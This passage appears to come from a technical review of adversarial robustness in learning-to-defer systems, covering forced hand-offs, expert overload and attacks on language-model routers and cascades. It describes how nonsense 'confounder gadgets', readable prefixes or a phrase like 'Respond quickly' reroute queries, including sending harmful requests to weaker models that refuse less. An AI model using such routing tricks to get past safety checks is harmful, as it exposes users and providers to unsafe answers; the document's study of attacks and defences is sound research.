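All these systems are fixed before the attacker acts. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) instead gives the learner the whole batch of unlabelled test inputs before it classifies any of them. The attacker can put arbitrary inputs into this batch, not just slightly altered ones. The paper's algorithm still guarantees a low error rate on the batch and a low rejection rate on clean inputs if the true rule belongs to a class with limited VC dimension. VC dimension measures how many patterns of labels a class of rules can produce.

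An interval on a line shows why rejection can help against arbitrary inputs. Suppose the true rule labels points inside some interval positive and all others negative, and the training data has positive points between 2 and 5 and negative points below 1 and above 7. Every interval that fits these data labels 3 positive and 100 negative. The intervals differ only between 1 and 2 and between 5 and 7. A learner that rejects inputs in those gaps makes no mistakes, however strange the inputs are. It also rejects few clean inputs, because if many fell in the gaps, some would probably have appeared in training.

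The guarantee does not carry over easily to neural networks. Palumbo and colleagues attacked an implementation of the algorithm on CIFAR-10 and measured a robust accuracy of 14.5% with a setting that effectively switched off rejection. With other settings, robust accuracy was close to zero.

Palumbo and colleagues return to small changes and combine rejection with training on the test batch. Their method, TLDR, trains a network on the labelled training images and on the unlabelled test images, using the network's own predictions as labels for the latter. It then rejects any image for which PGD finds a differently labelled neighbour. The theorem behind it bounds the error rate by

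(d · log(2n) + log(1/δ)) / n

where d is the VC dimension, n is the number of training images and also of test images, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. With d = 10, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, this is about 1%. The bound requires that some classifier makes no errors under attacks of size 2ε/3, whereas the earlier result for test-batch training without rejection requires the same for 2ε. But under this weaker condition, the learner may fail to find any classifier that meets its criteria, and then the theorem guarantees nothing.

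Against image changes of up to 8/255, TLDR reaches 81.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 57.9% on CIFAR-100, while the best ordinary classifiers in the comparison reach 71.1% and 42.7%. The figures are not directly comparable, because TLDR's also count rejecting an altered image as a success. TLDR rejects 11.1% of the CIFAR-10 inputs, so it could label as few as 70.5% correctly, about the same as the best ordinary classifier. It does better by handing off many of the images an ordinary classifier would get wrong.

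A system can also score high robust accuracy with rejection while handing off most of its inputs. On MNIST, an adversarially trained network with rejection scores 96.8% but rejects 85.2% of its inputs, while TLDR scores 97.2% and rejects 12.6%.

TLDR has to be retrained for every new batch, and Palumbo and colleagues suggest batches about as large as the training set. If the training set has 50,000 images, a clinic that takes 1,000 photographs a day would need about 50 days to fill one batch, so the method is too slow for urgent diagnoses.

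### Abstaining as inputs arrive one by one

*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023), a more recent theoretical paper, considers inputs that arrive one at a time rather than in a batch. The learner answers or abstains on each input, then sees the true label. An attacker can insert any number of arbitrary inputs into a stream of clean ones. Wrong answers count as errors, and so do abstentions on clean inputs, but abstentions on inserted inputs do not.

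The algorithm keeps every rule that fits the labels so far and scores how much these rules can still disagree on typical clean inputs. For each new input, it works out what the score would become under either label:

- If both labels would leave at least 60% of the score, the algorithm abstains.
- Otherwise it predicts the label that would leave the higher score.

When the algorithm predicts wrongly, the true label cuts the score to less than 60% of its previous value. Ten mistakes in a row would leave less than about 0.6% of the starting score (0.6¹⁰), so the attacker can cause only a limited number of mistakes. The algorithm seldom abstains on clean inputs because they rarely leave the score high under both labels.

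This version assumes that the learner knows the distribution of clean inputs. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) instead estimates the score from samples. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) improves the bounds for both cases. If the learner knows the clean distribution, it makes at most on the order of d · log T mistakes over T rounds. If it doesn't, and the attacker does not adapt to its behaviour, it can keep both mistakes and false abstentions to the order of √(dT), and no algorithm can do better on both. With d = 10 and T = 10,000, that is about 316 of each, ignoring constants.

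These bounds are uninformative for a large network. If d is a million, √(dT) exceeds T until the system has handled a million cases. The setting also differs from deferral in two ways. A clinic learns the dermatologist's opinion on the cases it hands off but may never learn the correct diagnosis for those the model keeps. It also has to pay the dermatologist to read the attacker's inserted photographs, which the theory lets the learner skip without penalty.

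### What a competent expert changes

The other reply to Tramèr's theorem is that it counts the rejection of a clean image as a failure, but in a deferral system the expert then answers. In the clinic example, handing off to the dermatologist incurs an average loss of 0.20, compared with 1 for a wrong answer from the model.

Suppose Laidlaw and Feizi's CIFAR-10 classifiers could hand off inputs to an expert with these costs. The first three columns of the table give their measurements in percent, except in the last row. The last two columns give the resulting average loss, assuming the attacker causes a wrong answer wherever the tests found one possible and forces a hand-off everywhere else.

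| System | Clean images rejected | Clean images mislabelled | Open to a wrong answer | Loss, no attack | Loss, all images attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rejection | 0 | 22.9 | 50.9 | 0.229 | 0.509 |
| Margin of 4/255 | 30.1 | 7.0 | 29.2 | 0.130 | 0.434 |
| Margin of 8/255 | 47.7 | 2.6 | 11.7 | 0.121 | 0.294 |
| CARL, cautious setting | 46.5 | 0.8 | 12.1 | 0.101 | 0.297 |
| Everything to the expert | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 |

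With this expert, rejecting almost half of the clean images is a good policy. Without an attack, CARL's loss is half that of sending every image to the expert, even though it labels only 52.8% of clean images correctly, which would be poor for an ordinary classifier. It keeps this advantage until attackers alter about half of the images.

When every image is under attack, sending everything to the expert is best. Rejecting an image can replace a wrong answer with the expert's, but the loss is still 0.20. To get below 0.20, the model has to label every altered version of some images correctly, which is ordinary robustness.

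The result depends on the expert's fee. If the fee were 0.35 instead of 0.05, the loss from a hand-off would be 0.50, and the classifier that never rejects would have a lower loss than CARL both without an attack (0.229 against 0.241) and with every image attacked (0.509 against 0.561).

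## Forcing needless hand-offs until experts are overloaded

Sending every case to the expert can be the best policy under attack, but only if the expert has time for all of them. Suppose a screening service handles 10,000 cases a day and normally defers 5% of them, or 500, to experts who can take 600. An attacker who controls 2% of the traffic alters those 200 cases so that the system defers them all. The other 9,800 cases still produce 490 hand-offs, so the load rises to

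490 + 200 = 690

The experts have no time for 90 of the 690 hand-offs. If the service picks these 90 at random and uses the model's answers for them, about 90 × 490/690 = 64 are genuine hand-offs. The attacker never touched these 64 cases, but they become missed deferrals. If the model errs on 27% of them and the experts would err on 15%, as in the clinic example, this adds about eight wrong diagnoses a day.

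Spare capacity protects the service until the attacker controls about 1.05% of the traffic, when the load passes 600. Beyond that point, the damage grows quickly.

| Attacker's share of traffic | Hand-offs a day | Beyond capacity | Genuine hand-offs left to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 595 | 0 | 0 |
| 2% | 690 | 90 | 64 (13%) |
| 5% | 975 | 375 | 183 (38%) |
| 10% | 1,450 | 850 | 264 (59%) |

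Giving priority to the cases where the expert's score exceeds the model's by the largest margin can be worse than choosing at random. If an attacker can push the margins of all 200 altered cases above those of the genuine cases, the expert reads all 200, and the 90 cases that fall back to the model are all genuine.

The service could also queue the 90 cases for the next day. Every genuine hand-off would still reach an expert, but the backlog would grow by 90 cases a day. After ten days, 900 cases are waiting, and a new case waits a day and a half. When the attack stops, the experts have room for only 100 extra cases a day, so the backlog takes nine more days to clear. This delay matters little for a routine mole check, but for an X-ray from an emergency department, it could do more harm than relying on the model.

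### Earlier attacks on limited capacity

Floods of false alarms are an old problem in network security, where software raises alarms and human analysts check them. *An Achilles' Heel in Signature-Based IDS* (Patton, Yurcik and Doss, 2001) describes such an attack on Snort, a detector that compares network traffic with a list of known attack patterns. An attacker who reads the list can send harmless packets that match it and hide a real intrusion among the resulting alarms. A program called Stick automated the attack. Snort's developers responded by checking whether a packet belonged to an established connection, which made false alarms harder to trigger.

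*A Panda? No, It's a Sloth* (Hong, Kaya and colleagues, 2021) targets computing capacity instead. A multi-exit network has small classifiers at several depths and stops at the first one that is confident enough, so easy images take less computation. The paper's attack, DeepSloth, alters an image so that these classifiers spread their probability almost evenly over the classes and the network runs to the end. By the paper's measure, it removed 90–100% of the benefit of early exits. When a small device ran the first layers and a remote server ran the rest, answers took 1.5 to 5 times as long. Ordinary adversarial training gave only limited protection.

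### Routers between a cheap and an expensive language model

The most thorough measurements of forced hand-offs come from studies of language-model routers. A router scores each query and sends it to a strong, expensive model if the score passes a threshold, and to a weak, cheap one otherwise. In learning-to-defer terms, the router is a rejector and the strong model is its expert.

Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025), in *Rerouting LLM Routers*, attack four open-source routers by placing a short string of nonsense in front of the query. They call the string a confounder gadget and build it from ten tokens, which are words or pieces of words:

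1. Start with ten identical tokens.
2. Pick a position at random and try 32 random replacements for the token there.
3. Keep the version with the highest router score, and repeat up to 100 times.

The search needs the router's scores but not its gradients. It scores the gadget alone, without a query, and the attacker then puts the same gadget in front of every query. Building a gadget took about half an hour for the slowest router.

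Shafran and colleagues set the thresholds so that about half the queries would go to the strong model. Across four routers and three sets of test questions, the strong model actually received between 43% and 81% of queries. With a gadget, its share rose to between 88% and 100%, reaching 100% in six of the twelve combinations. No query moved from the strong model to the weak one.

The user who sends such a query gets a better answer. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 44–50% to 63–67%. The paper reports 57% for the strong model alone, so part of the gain must have another cause, perhaps an easier sample of questions. An attacker may simply want the strong model's answers at the weak model's price, without intending to harm the provider.

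An attacker who cannot query the target's scores can build the gadget on a different router. Gadgets built this way moved an average of about 70% of the weak model's queries to the strong one, though only 16% in one pairing. Lengthening the gadget to 50 tokens raised the average to 84%. Simply asking for the strong model is much less effective. Four instructions to treat the query as complex had the opposite effect on one router, which then sent the weak model every mathematics problem it would otherwise have sent to the strong one.

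Shafran and colleagues also tried the gadgets on commercial routers in late 2024, using 72 open-ended questions:

- Unify normally sent 49% of the questions to the strong model. The gadgets moved 79–91% of the rest there and raised the cost from $0.13 to about $0.22.
- NotDiamond already sent 82% to the strong model. The gadgets moved 15–21% of the rest.
- OpenRouter normally sent 96% to Llama-3-70b and 4% to GPT-4o. Nine of the 40 gadgets sent every question to GPT-4o, which raised the cost from $0.03 to $0.25. The others changed nothing.

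These costs apply when every query carries a gadget. If only 2% did, Unify's bill would rise by about 1.4%, and the provider could meet the extra demand by buying more computing. In the screening example, the same share of traffic left 13% of the genuine hand-offs without an expert. A service is most exposed if its experts have little spare time and it normally defers few cases, since each altered case is then likely to be an extra hand-off.

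### Holding queries at the weak model

The same search can minimise the router's score to keep queries away from the strong model. *RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests both directions on the same four routers, with GPT-4o as the strong model. The table gives the percentage of GSM8K problems that changed models, out of those the attacker wanted to move. In the "scores known" columns, the attacker uses the router's scores. In the others, GPT-4o writes a readable prefix that imitates queries the target model usually gets.

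| Router | To strong, scores known | To strong, readable prefix | To weak, scores known | To weak, readable prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT classifier | 98.6 | 90.4 | 74.2 | 38.8 |
| Matrix factorisation | 99.2 | 62.8 | 94.8 | 77.4 |
| Similarity ranking | 89.6 | 79.4 | 71.4 | 17.8 |
| Llama-3-8B classifier | 85.8 | 41.0 | 10.4 | 29.8 |

Zhang and colleagues describe the readable prefix as an attack that needs no knowledge of the router. But they pick the example queries using scores from the same four routers they then attack, so an attacker without those scores might do worse.

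Keeping queries on the weak model is harder than forcing them up to the strong one. On the other two sets of questions, most attempts to reach the weak model succeed less than 60% of the time. Against the Llama-based router, they can backfire. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, the nonsense prefix lowered the weak model's share from 50% to 32.5%. Shafran and colleagues had earlier found that gadgets meant to keep queries on the weak model moved 21–55% of its queries up instead when used against this router. Zhang and colleagues suggest that rare words make any query look more complex. This would explain why the asymmetry did not appear in the attacks on CIFAR-100, where an attacker could send nearly every image to the model.

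When the attack succeeds, it causes missed deferrals. With the matrix-factorisation router, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 38.0% to 15.1%, close to the weak model's 14%. On a set of harmful requests, the share that got a harmful answer rose from 42.8% to 73.4%, because the weak model refuses less often.

### Cascades that ask the weak model first

In a cascade, the weak model answers every query, and the system calls the strong one only if that answer looks unreliable. *Forced Deferral* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) attacks cascades that answer questions about images and defer when the weak model's confidence is low. The attacker shrinks the image slightly and puts a patterned frame 16 pixels wide around it. The frame is visible, but that doesn't matter if the attacker is the user. The picture inside stays intact, so the strong model can still answer the question.

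The attacker does not know how the cascade measures confidence, so the frame has to lower every measure the cascade is likely to use. DeepSloth pushed a network's outputs towards equal probabilities. Liu and colleagues reject this target because it ignores which words the model rated as likely, so the frame might damage content that the strong model needs. They instead divide the model's raw scores on the clean image by a temperature T of 3 or 4 and train the frame to reproduce the flatter probabilities that result. If the model gives three words probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, a temperature of 3 changes them to 0.58, 0.26 and 0.16, which keeps their order but reduces the first word's lead.

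The same frame works on all images. On MMMU, a set of college-level questions, it lowered the average probability that Google's small Gemma model assigned to its own answer from 0.87 to 0.04. The average similarity between the model's repeated answers, which some cascades use instead of probability, fell from 0.55 to 0.30. Training the frame requires internal scores from the weak model or a related one, which attackers can often get because many weak models are open.

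*When Efficiency Backfires* (Sun, Chen and Li, 2026) adds a suffix to text queries instead. One part of the suffix targets the weak model and the other targets the module that decides whether to escalate, since an attack on only one may fail when the other compensates. Across 33 cascades, the largest reported effects were a 148.9% increase in token cost and an 84.6% reduction in accuracy. These maximums don't indicate the effect on a typical cascade.

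### Filtering the queries

The nonsense in a confounder gadget is easy to spot. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model, and for one gadget, a perplexity threshold caught 97% of the altered GSM8K queries while flagging 3% of the normal ones. Shafran and colleagues then changed the search to maximise

router score − 0.01 · |perplexity of the gadget − typical perplexity of a query|

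With a gadget built this way, the same threshold caught none of the altered queries. The constraint weakened the attack somewhat, but the gadgets still moved between 51% and 100% of the weak model's queries to the strong one. They tested no other defence. They discuss having a second language model inspect or rephrase each query, but consider both impractical because the extra call could cost as much as the router saves. A clinic could more easily afford such a check, since an hour of a dermatologist's time costs far more than a call to a language model.

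Zhang and colleagues compare more defences. A majority vote among the four routers barely helps, because the prefixes work on several routers at once. Prompt Guard, a filter for malicious prompts, catches most of the altered queries but also flags nearly all normal ones. Their own filter, RerouteGuard, compares each query with four normal ones. A network trained on pairs of queries votes on whether the query is of the same kind as the normal ones. The filter detects nearly all the altered queries. However, the test prefixes come from the same three attack methods as the training prefixes, so this result is weak evidence that the filter would detect new kinds of attack.

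They also test attackers who take the filter into account. An attacker who uses only the router's and filter's scores never succeeds, but one with access to gradients still reroutes 26–32% of the queries. The true figure could be higher, because the printed formula for the gradient attack rewards prefixes that the filter recognises as adversarial. This may be a misprint, or it may have weakened the attack.

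A filter's mistakes matter most on difficult queries. RerouteGuard is right on 96% of complex normal queries, so it blocks about 4% of the queries that most need the strong model. In the screening example, the same rate would affect about 20 of the 500 genuine hand-offs each day, even without an attack. The service cannot discard a patient's photograph, and if it gives every flagged case to the model, an attacker gains a new way to cause a missed deferral by adding an obvious trigger to the victim's file.

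### Limits on workload

*Probabilistic Learning to Defer* (Nguyen, Do and Carneiro, 2025) treats the choice of agent as a hidden variable and constrains each agent's average share of the cases during training. This can stop a rejector from overusing its best expert on ordinary data, but it doesn't limit deferrals when the inputs change. A rejector trained to defer 5% of normal cases would still defer all 200 altered ones.

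The "budget" in *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) refers to the expert answers used to train the rejector. The method reduces how many are needed, but does not limit the experts' workload after training. Neither paper tests its method against an attacker.

A limit that applies during operation does protect the experts. If the service raises its deferral threshold until only 600 cases pass, they read 600 cases instead of 690. But the other 90 go to the model, which is how the flood caused missed deferrals.

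Limiting the number of hand-offs from each source can restrain an attacker while rarely affecting honest users. Suppose the 10,000 cases come from 100 clinics that send 100 each, and the attacker controls two of them. A limit of ten hand-offs a day per clinic cuts the attacker's total from 200 to 20 and brings the overall load to about 510, well within capacity. An honest clinic that normally defers 5% of its cases would exceed the limit on only about one day in 90. A limit of six would be too tight, because an honest clinic would exceed it on nearly one day in four.

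Shafran and colleagues propose something similar for routers, with a threshold for each user that adapts to keep the share of queries sent to the strong model steady. They did not test it, and they point out that it would misjudge new users until it had enough data and that an attacker could open a new account for every query. In the screening example, 200 accounts with one case each would get all 200 cases past a limit of ten. Fake accounts are easy to create on a public website but much harder to create in a network of registered clinics. A fixed limit would also penalise a clinic that specialises in melanoma and has good reason to defer more often.

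### Experts who tire

The calculations so far assume the experts stay equally accurate up to their limit of 600 cases. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. If a flood of cases raised the clinic dermatologist's error rate by the same 11 points, from 15% to 26%, her expected loss, including the 0.05 fee, would be 0.31. That is higher than the model's 0.27, so the rejector should then stop sending her these cases.

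Mou and colleagues build a rejector that can make this adjustment. Its recurrent network carries information from one case to the next, and the rejector receives the expert's latest known result as an input. This result is available only when the rejector has deferred the case and someone has verified the answer. On CIFAR-10, with simulated experts whose accuracy follows that of three real annotators, the method gains 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points over a rejector that ignores time. On chest X-rays, it raises the average AUROC, a measure of how well the system ranks sick patients above healthy ones, from 0.792 to 0.836. For the X-ray test, Mou and colleagues exaggerated the radiologists' decline to make differences between the methods easier to see.

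Most of the gain on CIFAR-10 comes from learning the expert's usual pattern over a session. Withholding all feedback reduces that gain by at most 0.36 points. A flood of needless hand-offs would break the usual pattern, so the rejector would have to rely on feedback, which helps less. When the simulated expert's accuracy suddenly dropped by 15 points, feedback added only 0.58 points for the annotator with the steepest decline.

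The main experiments include no attacker, and the simulated experts could not be overloaded, because their accuracy depends on their position in the sequence, not on how many cases they have read. Mou and colleagues mention another 2026 method that models accuracy as a function of accumulated workload and limits the share of cases the model keeps.

An attacker could also exploit feedback by submitting cases that the expert is likely to get wrong. This would make her look tired, and the rejector would then keep other patients' cases that she could have diagnosed correctly. The effect might outlast the attack because, as Mou and colleagues note, a system that rarely defers cannot detect when its expert has recovered. They suggest deferring an occasional case to gather feedback.

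### Reports from deployed systems

No published report seems to describe a malicious attack on a deployed system that learns when to defer to people. The tests on Unify, NotDiamond and OpenRouter involved commercial products, but the researchers sent their own queries and harmed no other users.

The closest thing to a real incident involves the router in OpenAI's GPT-5. Zhang and colleagues write that malicious attackers hijacked it by adding "Respond quickly" to a harmful request, so that it sent the request to a cheaper, less secure model. Their source is a blog post by Adversa AI, a security company, announcing what it calls a new class of vulnerability. That announcement is not evidence that criminals have used the weakness. Even if the claim is accurate, the technique keeps queries at a weak model rather than flooding an expert with them.

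## What the tests assume about attackers and experts

The attackers in both papers on learning to defer can compute the system's gradients. For the untargeted attack, they also know the true label, the consultation fees and every expert's answer. Few real attackers would know all this, so the papers may overstate the damage. They may also understate it, because the tests rely on one search method and, in the two-stage case, assume that an altered image never misleads an expert.

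### What an attacker has to know

An attacker may find the fees on a price list and get the model's answer from a copy of the model. Sometimes the attacker already knows the true label, as when someone files a false insurance claim. Otherwise, the attacker can approximate it with another accurate model, as Galil and El-Yaniv suggested for attacks on confidence. The expert's answer is harder to get. A dermatologist, for example, gives one only after the system defers the case, which an attacker who wants a missed deferral has to prevent.

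In the clinic example, this last gap hardly matters. On the photographs that the system normally sends to the dermatologist, the model errs 27% of the time and she errs 15%. Suppose their errors are independent and the attacker can move any photograph to the model. Without an attack, the expected loss is 0.200.

| What the attacker knows | Photographs moved to the model | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
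| Nothing about the answers | 100% | 0.270 |
| A rough guess at the model's errors | 29% | 0.358 |
| Exactly which photographs the model gets wrong | 27% | 0.416 |
| The dermatologist's answers as well | 23% | 0.418 |

The rough guess comes from a substitute model that detects 80% of the model's errors and wrongly flags 10% of its right answers as errors. The dermatologist is usually right, so the attacker can assume she is. The simulated experts on CIFAR-100 are even more predictable. Anyone who knows a photograph's class and each expert's list of classes can predict with at least 94% accuracy whether an expert will be right.

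An attacker without access to gradients can build the perturbation on a substitute rejector and hope that it transfers, or query the real system and keep the changes that help. Neither paper on deferral tests these options, so the evidence comes from related systems. Shafran and colleagues' prefixes mostly transferred from one language-model router to another, and Obadinma and colleagues ruined a classifier's calibration using only queries. A substitute rejector is probably harder to build than a substitute classifier, because it has to imitate a choice that depends on the experts' past performance, and outsiders seldom have records of that performance.

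Queries are also riskier for the attacker when a person answers them. An attacker who wants to prevent a hand-off starts with a photograph that the system defers, so the dermatologist sees every failed attempt. She would probably notice after a few dozen nearly identical moles. When an attacker wants to force a hand-off, the model answers every failed attempt and the dermatologist sees only the one that succeeds. Query limits and checks for near-duplicates therefore matter most for the cases that the model answers itself.

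### How a search can miss harmful images

PGD follows the slope of a loss. If a defence makes that slope useless without removing the harmful images, PGD fails and the system looks robust. Researchers call this gradient masking. Suppose a system rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 17 before scoring the image. A tiny change usually doesn't affect the rounded value, so the slope is zero and PGD does not move. But changing a pixel from 8 to 9 moves its rounded value from 0 to 17, and an attacker who ignores the slope can use that jump.

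In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a single conference. They found that seven relied on masked gradients, and broke six of those completely and one partly. PixelDefend, for example, used an image generator to clean each picture before an ordinary network classified it. Its reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 46% under attacks of up to 8/255. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 9% by running the cleaning step normally but computing the gradient as if the step left the image unchanged.

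An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs around a particular defence. Developers can try to build one and still miss weaknesses in their own defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen published defences whose developers had already tried to test them adaptively.

AutoAttack, also from 2020, automates part of this work by running four attacks with fixed settings. According to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), two are improved versions of PGD, one with the usual cross-entropy loss and one with a loss based on differences between scores. The third, the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, looks for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only queries, so masked gradients do not stop it.

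According to *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, AutoAttack's developers retested more than 50 defended models and measured lower accuracy in all but one case, often by more than 10 percentage points. The review also cites newer failures. Diffusion purification, a successor to PixelDefend's idea, had looked stronger than it was because testers computed its gradients wrongly and cleaned each image only once. It still failed when they took a majority vote over several cleanings. AutoAttack was still the standard tool of RobustBench, the reference benchmark for robustness, when *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* appeared in September 2026.

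One of the review's examples is TRADES, an established training method that adds a penalty to the ordinary loss when a network's output changes within the budget. TRADES masks gradients under some combinations of batch size, learning rate and penalty weight. This is directly relevant to deferral because the defences for learning to defer also add a penalty of this kind to a loss.

### What the defended rejector's results leave open

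SARD, the two-stage defence, trains the rejector on the following term, summed over all agents j:

τⱼ · [−log pⱼ + ν · (the largest change in agent j's leads over the other agents within the budget)]

Here τⱼ is the aggregated cost, pⱼ is the agent's share on the clean image, and ν sets the weight of the stability penalty. As with the smooth loss for one-stage systems, the proof that this loss is always at least as large as the surrogate it stands in for requires a minimum weight on the penalty. On CIFAR-100 that minimum is √3 (about 1.73), but ν is only 0.01, so the evidence for SARD, too, comes from its test results.

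The penalty is also small in absolute terms. In the clinic example, an attack could lower the margin by 0.376, enough to prevent a hand-off. With ν at 0.01, the penalty for that weakness adds about 0.002 to an average loss of 0.32. A penalty this small can still change a network over many rounds of training, but its size makes the large measured gains more surprising.

Each cell of the table gives the result that Montreuil and colleagues report for the undefended system, then the one for SARD.

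| | CIFAR-100, accuracy in % | California Housing, RMSE | Pascal VOC, mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 72.8 → 67.0 | 0.17 → 0.17 | 44.4 → 43.9 |
| Untargeted attack | 17.2 → 49.8 | 0.29 → 0.17 | 9.7 → 39.0 |
| Forced to the model | 61.1 → 64.8 | 0.19 → 0.17 | 39.5 → 39.5 |
| Forced to M₁ | 54.4 → 62.4 | 0.40 → 0.18 | 17.4 → 39.7 |
| Forced to M₂ | 45.4 → 62.1 | 0.21 → 0.18 | 20.4 → 39.6 |
| Forced to M₃ | 13.4 → 64.8 | 0.41 → 0.18 | no third expert |

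In the Pascal VOC column, the defended system scores between 39.0 and 39.7 whichever agent the attacker targets, close to the 39.5 that the model scores alone. The simplest explanation is that the rejector sends nearly every altered photograph to the model. If so, SARD prevents the worst misrouting, but every attack still causes missed deferrals and removes the gain from having experts. Adding random noise of the same size would help to explain this behavior. If the noise also lowers the score to about 39.5, the rejector is reacting to any disturbance.

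On CIFAR-100, an attack may reroute many more images than the drop in accuracy suggests. The attack that favours M₁ lowers the defended system's accuracy by 4.6 points. If the diverted images resemble the rest, that drop corresponds to about 35% of all images going to M₁, who is right 53.9% of the time. That much rerouting would be enough for an attacker who shares M₁'s fees.

The 40 short PGD steps, each a fortieth of the budget, may also have weakened the search. In training, the search has to start from an altered image because the stability penalty has no usable slope at the clean one. If the test attacks use the same step length and start from random points, a pixel value that begins at the wrong edge of the allowed range would need 80 steps to reach the opposite edge. After 40 steps, the values are on average only three quarters of the way from the clean image to the edge the attacker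 wants. In the clinic example, the margin then falls by 0.282 instead of 0.376. It ends at 0.018, just above zero, so the test counts a vulnerable photograph as safe.

### A stronger test for a rejector

AutoAttack has to be modified before it can be used on a rejector. Its score-difference loss needs at least three outputs, and the targeted version needs four, so neither works for a clinic with one model and one dermatologist, where the rejector has only two outputs. AutoAttack also assumes that each image has one correct output, but several agents can be right about the same case.

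A suitable loss would divide the agents into harmful ones, whose answers are wrong, and harmless ones, whose answers are right. The attacker then maximises

(highest score of a harmful agent) − (highest score of a harmless agent)

The attack succeeds when this difference is positive. In the earlier example, only the dermatologist diagnoses the photograph correctly. When she has a share of 0.6 and the other two agents have 0.2 each, the difference is −1.10. If her share grows to 0.8 and the others shrink to 0.1 each, the difference falls to −2.08, but the published untargeted objective rises, rewarding a harmless change. If the model instead has 0.6 and the other two have 0.2 each, the difference is +1.10 and the attack succeeds.

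A full test of a two-stage system could run as follows:

1. For each image, search separately for a perturbation that favours each harmful agent over the harmless ones.
2. Repeat every search from several random starting points, with steps long enough to cross the whole ball.
3. Add Square Attack and random noise. If either succeeds where the gradient search fails, the rejector probably masks its gradients.
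4. Count the image as a failure if any attempt succeeds, instead of averaging each attack separately.
5. Raise the budget until accuracy collapses. If it never does, the search is faulty.

If agents charge fees and the test also covers needless deferral, an expensive agent is a harmful choice even when its answer is right. The tester should therefore record the cost of the worst agent the attack reached as well as the number of wrong answers.

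This takes little compute compared with training. With 10,000 test images, at most four agents, five starting points and 100 steps, the gradient searches take at most 20 million passes through the rejector. One epoch of SARD training on CIFAR-100 takes about 8 million, because each of the 50,000 images needs 161 passes, and training lasts 1,500 epochs.

If the model reads the altered file too, the attacker may have to reverse two margins at once. The image must stay with the model, and the model must misdiagnose it. The search should then maximise the smaller of

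- the model's lead over the best expert in the rejector's scores
- the wrong diagnosis's lead over the right one in the model's scores

Taking the smaller of the two keeps the search on whichever condition is further from success. Suppose the gradients of both margins have an L1 norm of 12, spread evenly over the pixels, and point the same way on half of them. A budget of 8/255 can then lower the two margins by a combined 0.376. Reversing the deferral margin of 0.3 leaves 0.076 for the diagnosis. The attacker can therefore turn a barely correct diagnosis into a missed melanoma but cannot overturn a confident one, even if an attack on the diagnosis alone would succeed. Testing the rejector and the model separately would not reveal this limit.

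In a one-stage classifier, the same division applies to a single list of labels and experts. The true label and the experts who are right are harmless outputs, and all the others are harmful.

### Whether anyone has repeated the results

Nobody seems to have published such a test of either defence, and no independent group seems to have reproduced the results. The two-stage paper reports four trials on a single graphics processor, and Montreuil and colleagues say that their scripts are public, so a lack of computing power or code is unlikely to be the obstacle.

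Anyone trying to reproduce these experiments will find some details inconsistent or missing. For Pascal VOC, the main text describes the main model as a lightweight detector with a MobileNet backbone, while the appendix lists a larger ResNet-50 backbone. The one-stage paper gives the attack budgets for its experiments but not the number of PGD steps. Montreuil and colleagues say they averaged its results over three runs, but they don't report how much the results varied between runs for DermaMNIST or COIL 2000.

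A useful replication would start with the undefended systems, because their failures are the least disputed part of this work. If a stronger search for attacks barely lowers the defended systems' accuracy any further, there will be much better evidence that the defences work. If accuracy collapses, as PixelDefend's did, defending these systems remains an open problem even at the small budgets in these tests.

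### Small changes and human experts

None of the seven data sets in the two papers includes answers people gave during the experiments. The experts are either random processes or neural networks, and on COIL 2000 the networks' predictions also involve rules and noise.

The two-stage tests score all these experts on the clean image. For a human expert, this assumes that the perturbation doesn't affect perception, which psychologists and computer scientists have tested in other settings. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) built perturbations that misled several networks at once and showed the altered pictures to people. Each picture appeared for roughly 60 to 70 milliseconds before a masking pattern replaced it, and the viewer chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The perturbation budget was 32/255,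 four times the usual 8/255.

People chose the wrong class more often on the altered pictures. Turning the same perturbation upside down before adding it caused fewer errors, so its pattern mattered as well as the loss of image quality. But people still made far fewer errors than networks, which fail almost completely on such pictures, and they saw each picture for only 70 milliseconds, which is barely enough time to take it in.

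In *Subtle Adversarial Image Manipulations Influence Both Human and Machine Perception*, Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) removed the time pressure and used perturbation budgets from 2/255 to 16/255. They showed people two altered versions of one picture and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat, even if the picture showed something else. Even at 2/255, people picked the version perturbed towards the requested class more often than the 50% expected by chance.

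The bias was modest, and participants had to choose between two pictures that looked almost the same, so the result doesn't show that anyone would mistake a vase for a cat. Neither experiment tested doctors or medical images. Together they make it unsafe to assume that perturbations have no effect on people, but they don't measure how often a dermatologist who can enlarge the photograph and examine the patient would make a mistake.

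In the clinic example, with a fee of 0.05, such an effect would have to raise the dermatologist's error rate from 15% to above 22% before the model became the better choice, assuming the model's error rate stays at 27%. A slight bias on borderline cases would probably not raise it that far. If the attack also misled the model, the dermatologist's error rate could rise even further before the model became the better choice.

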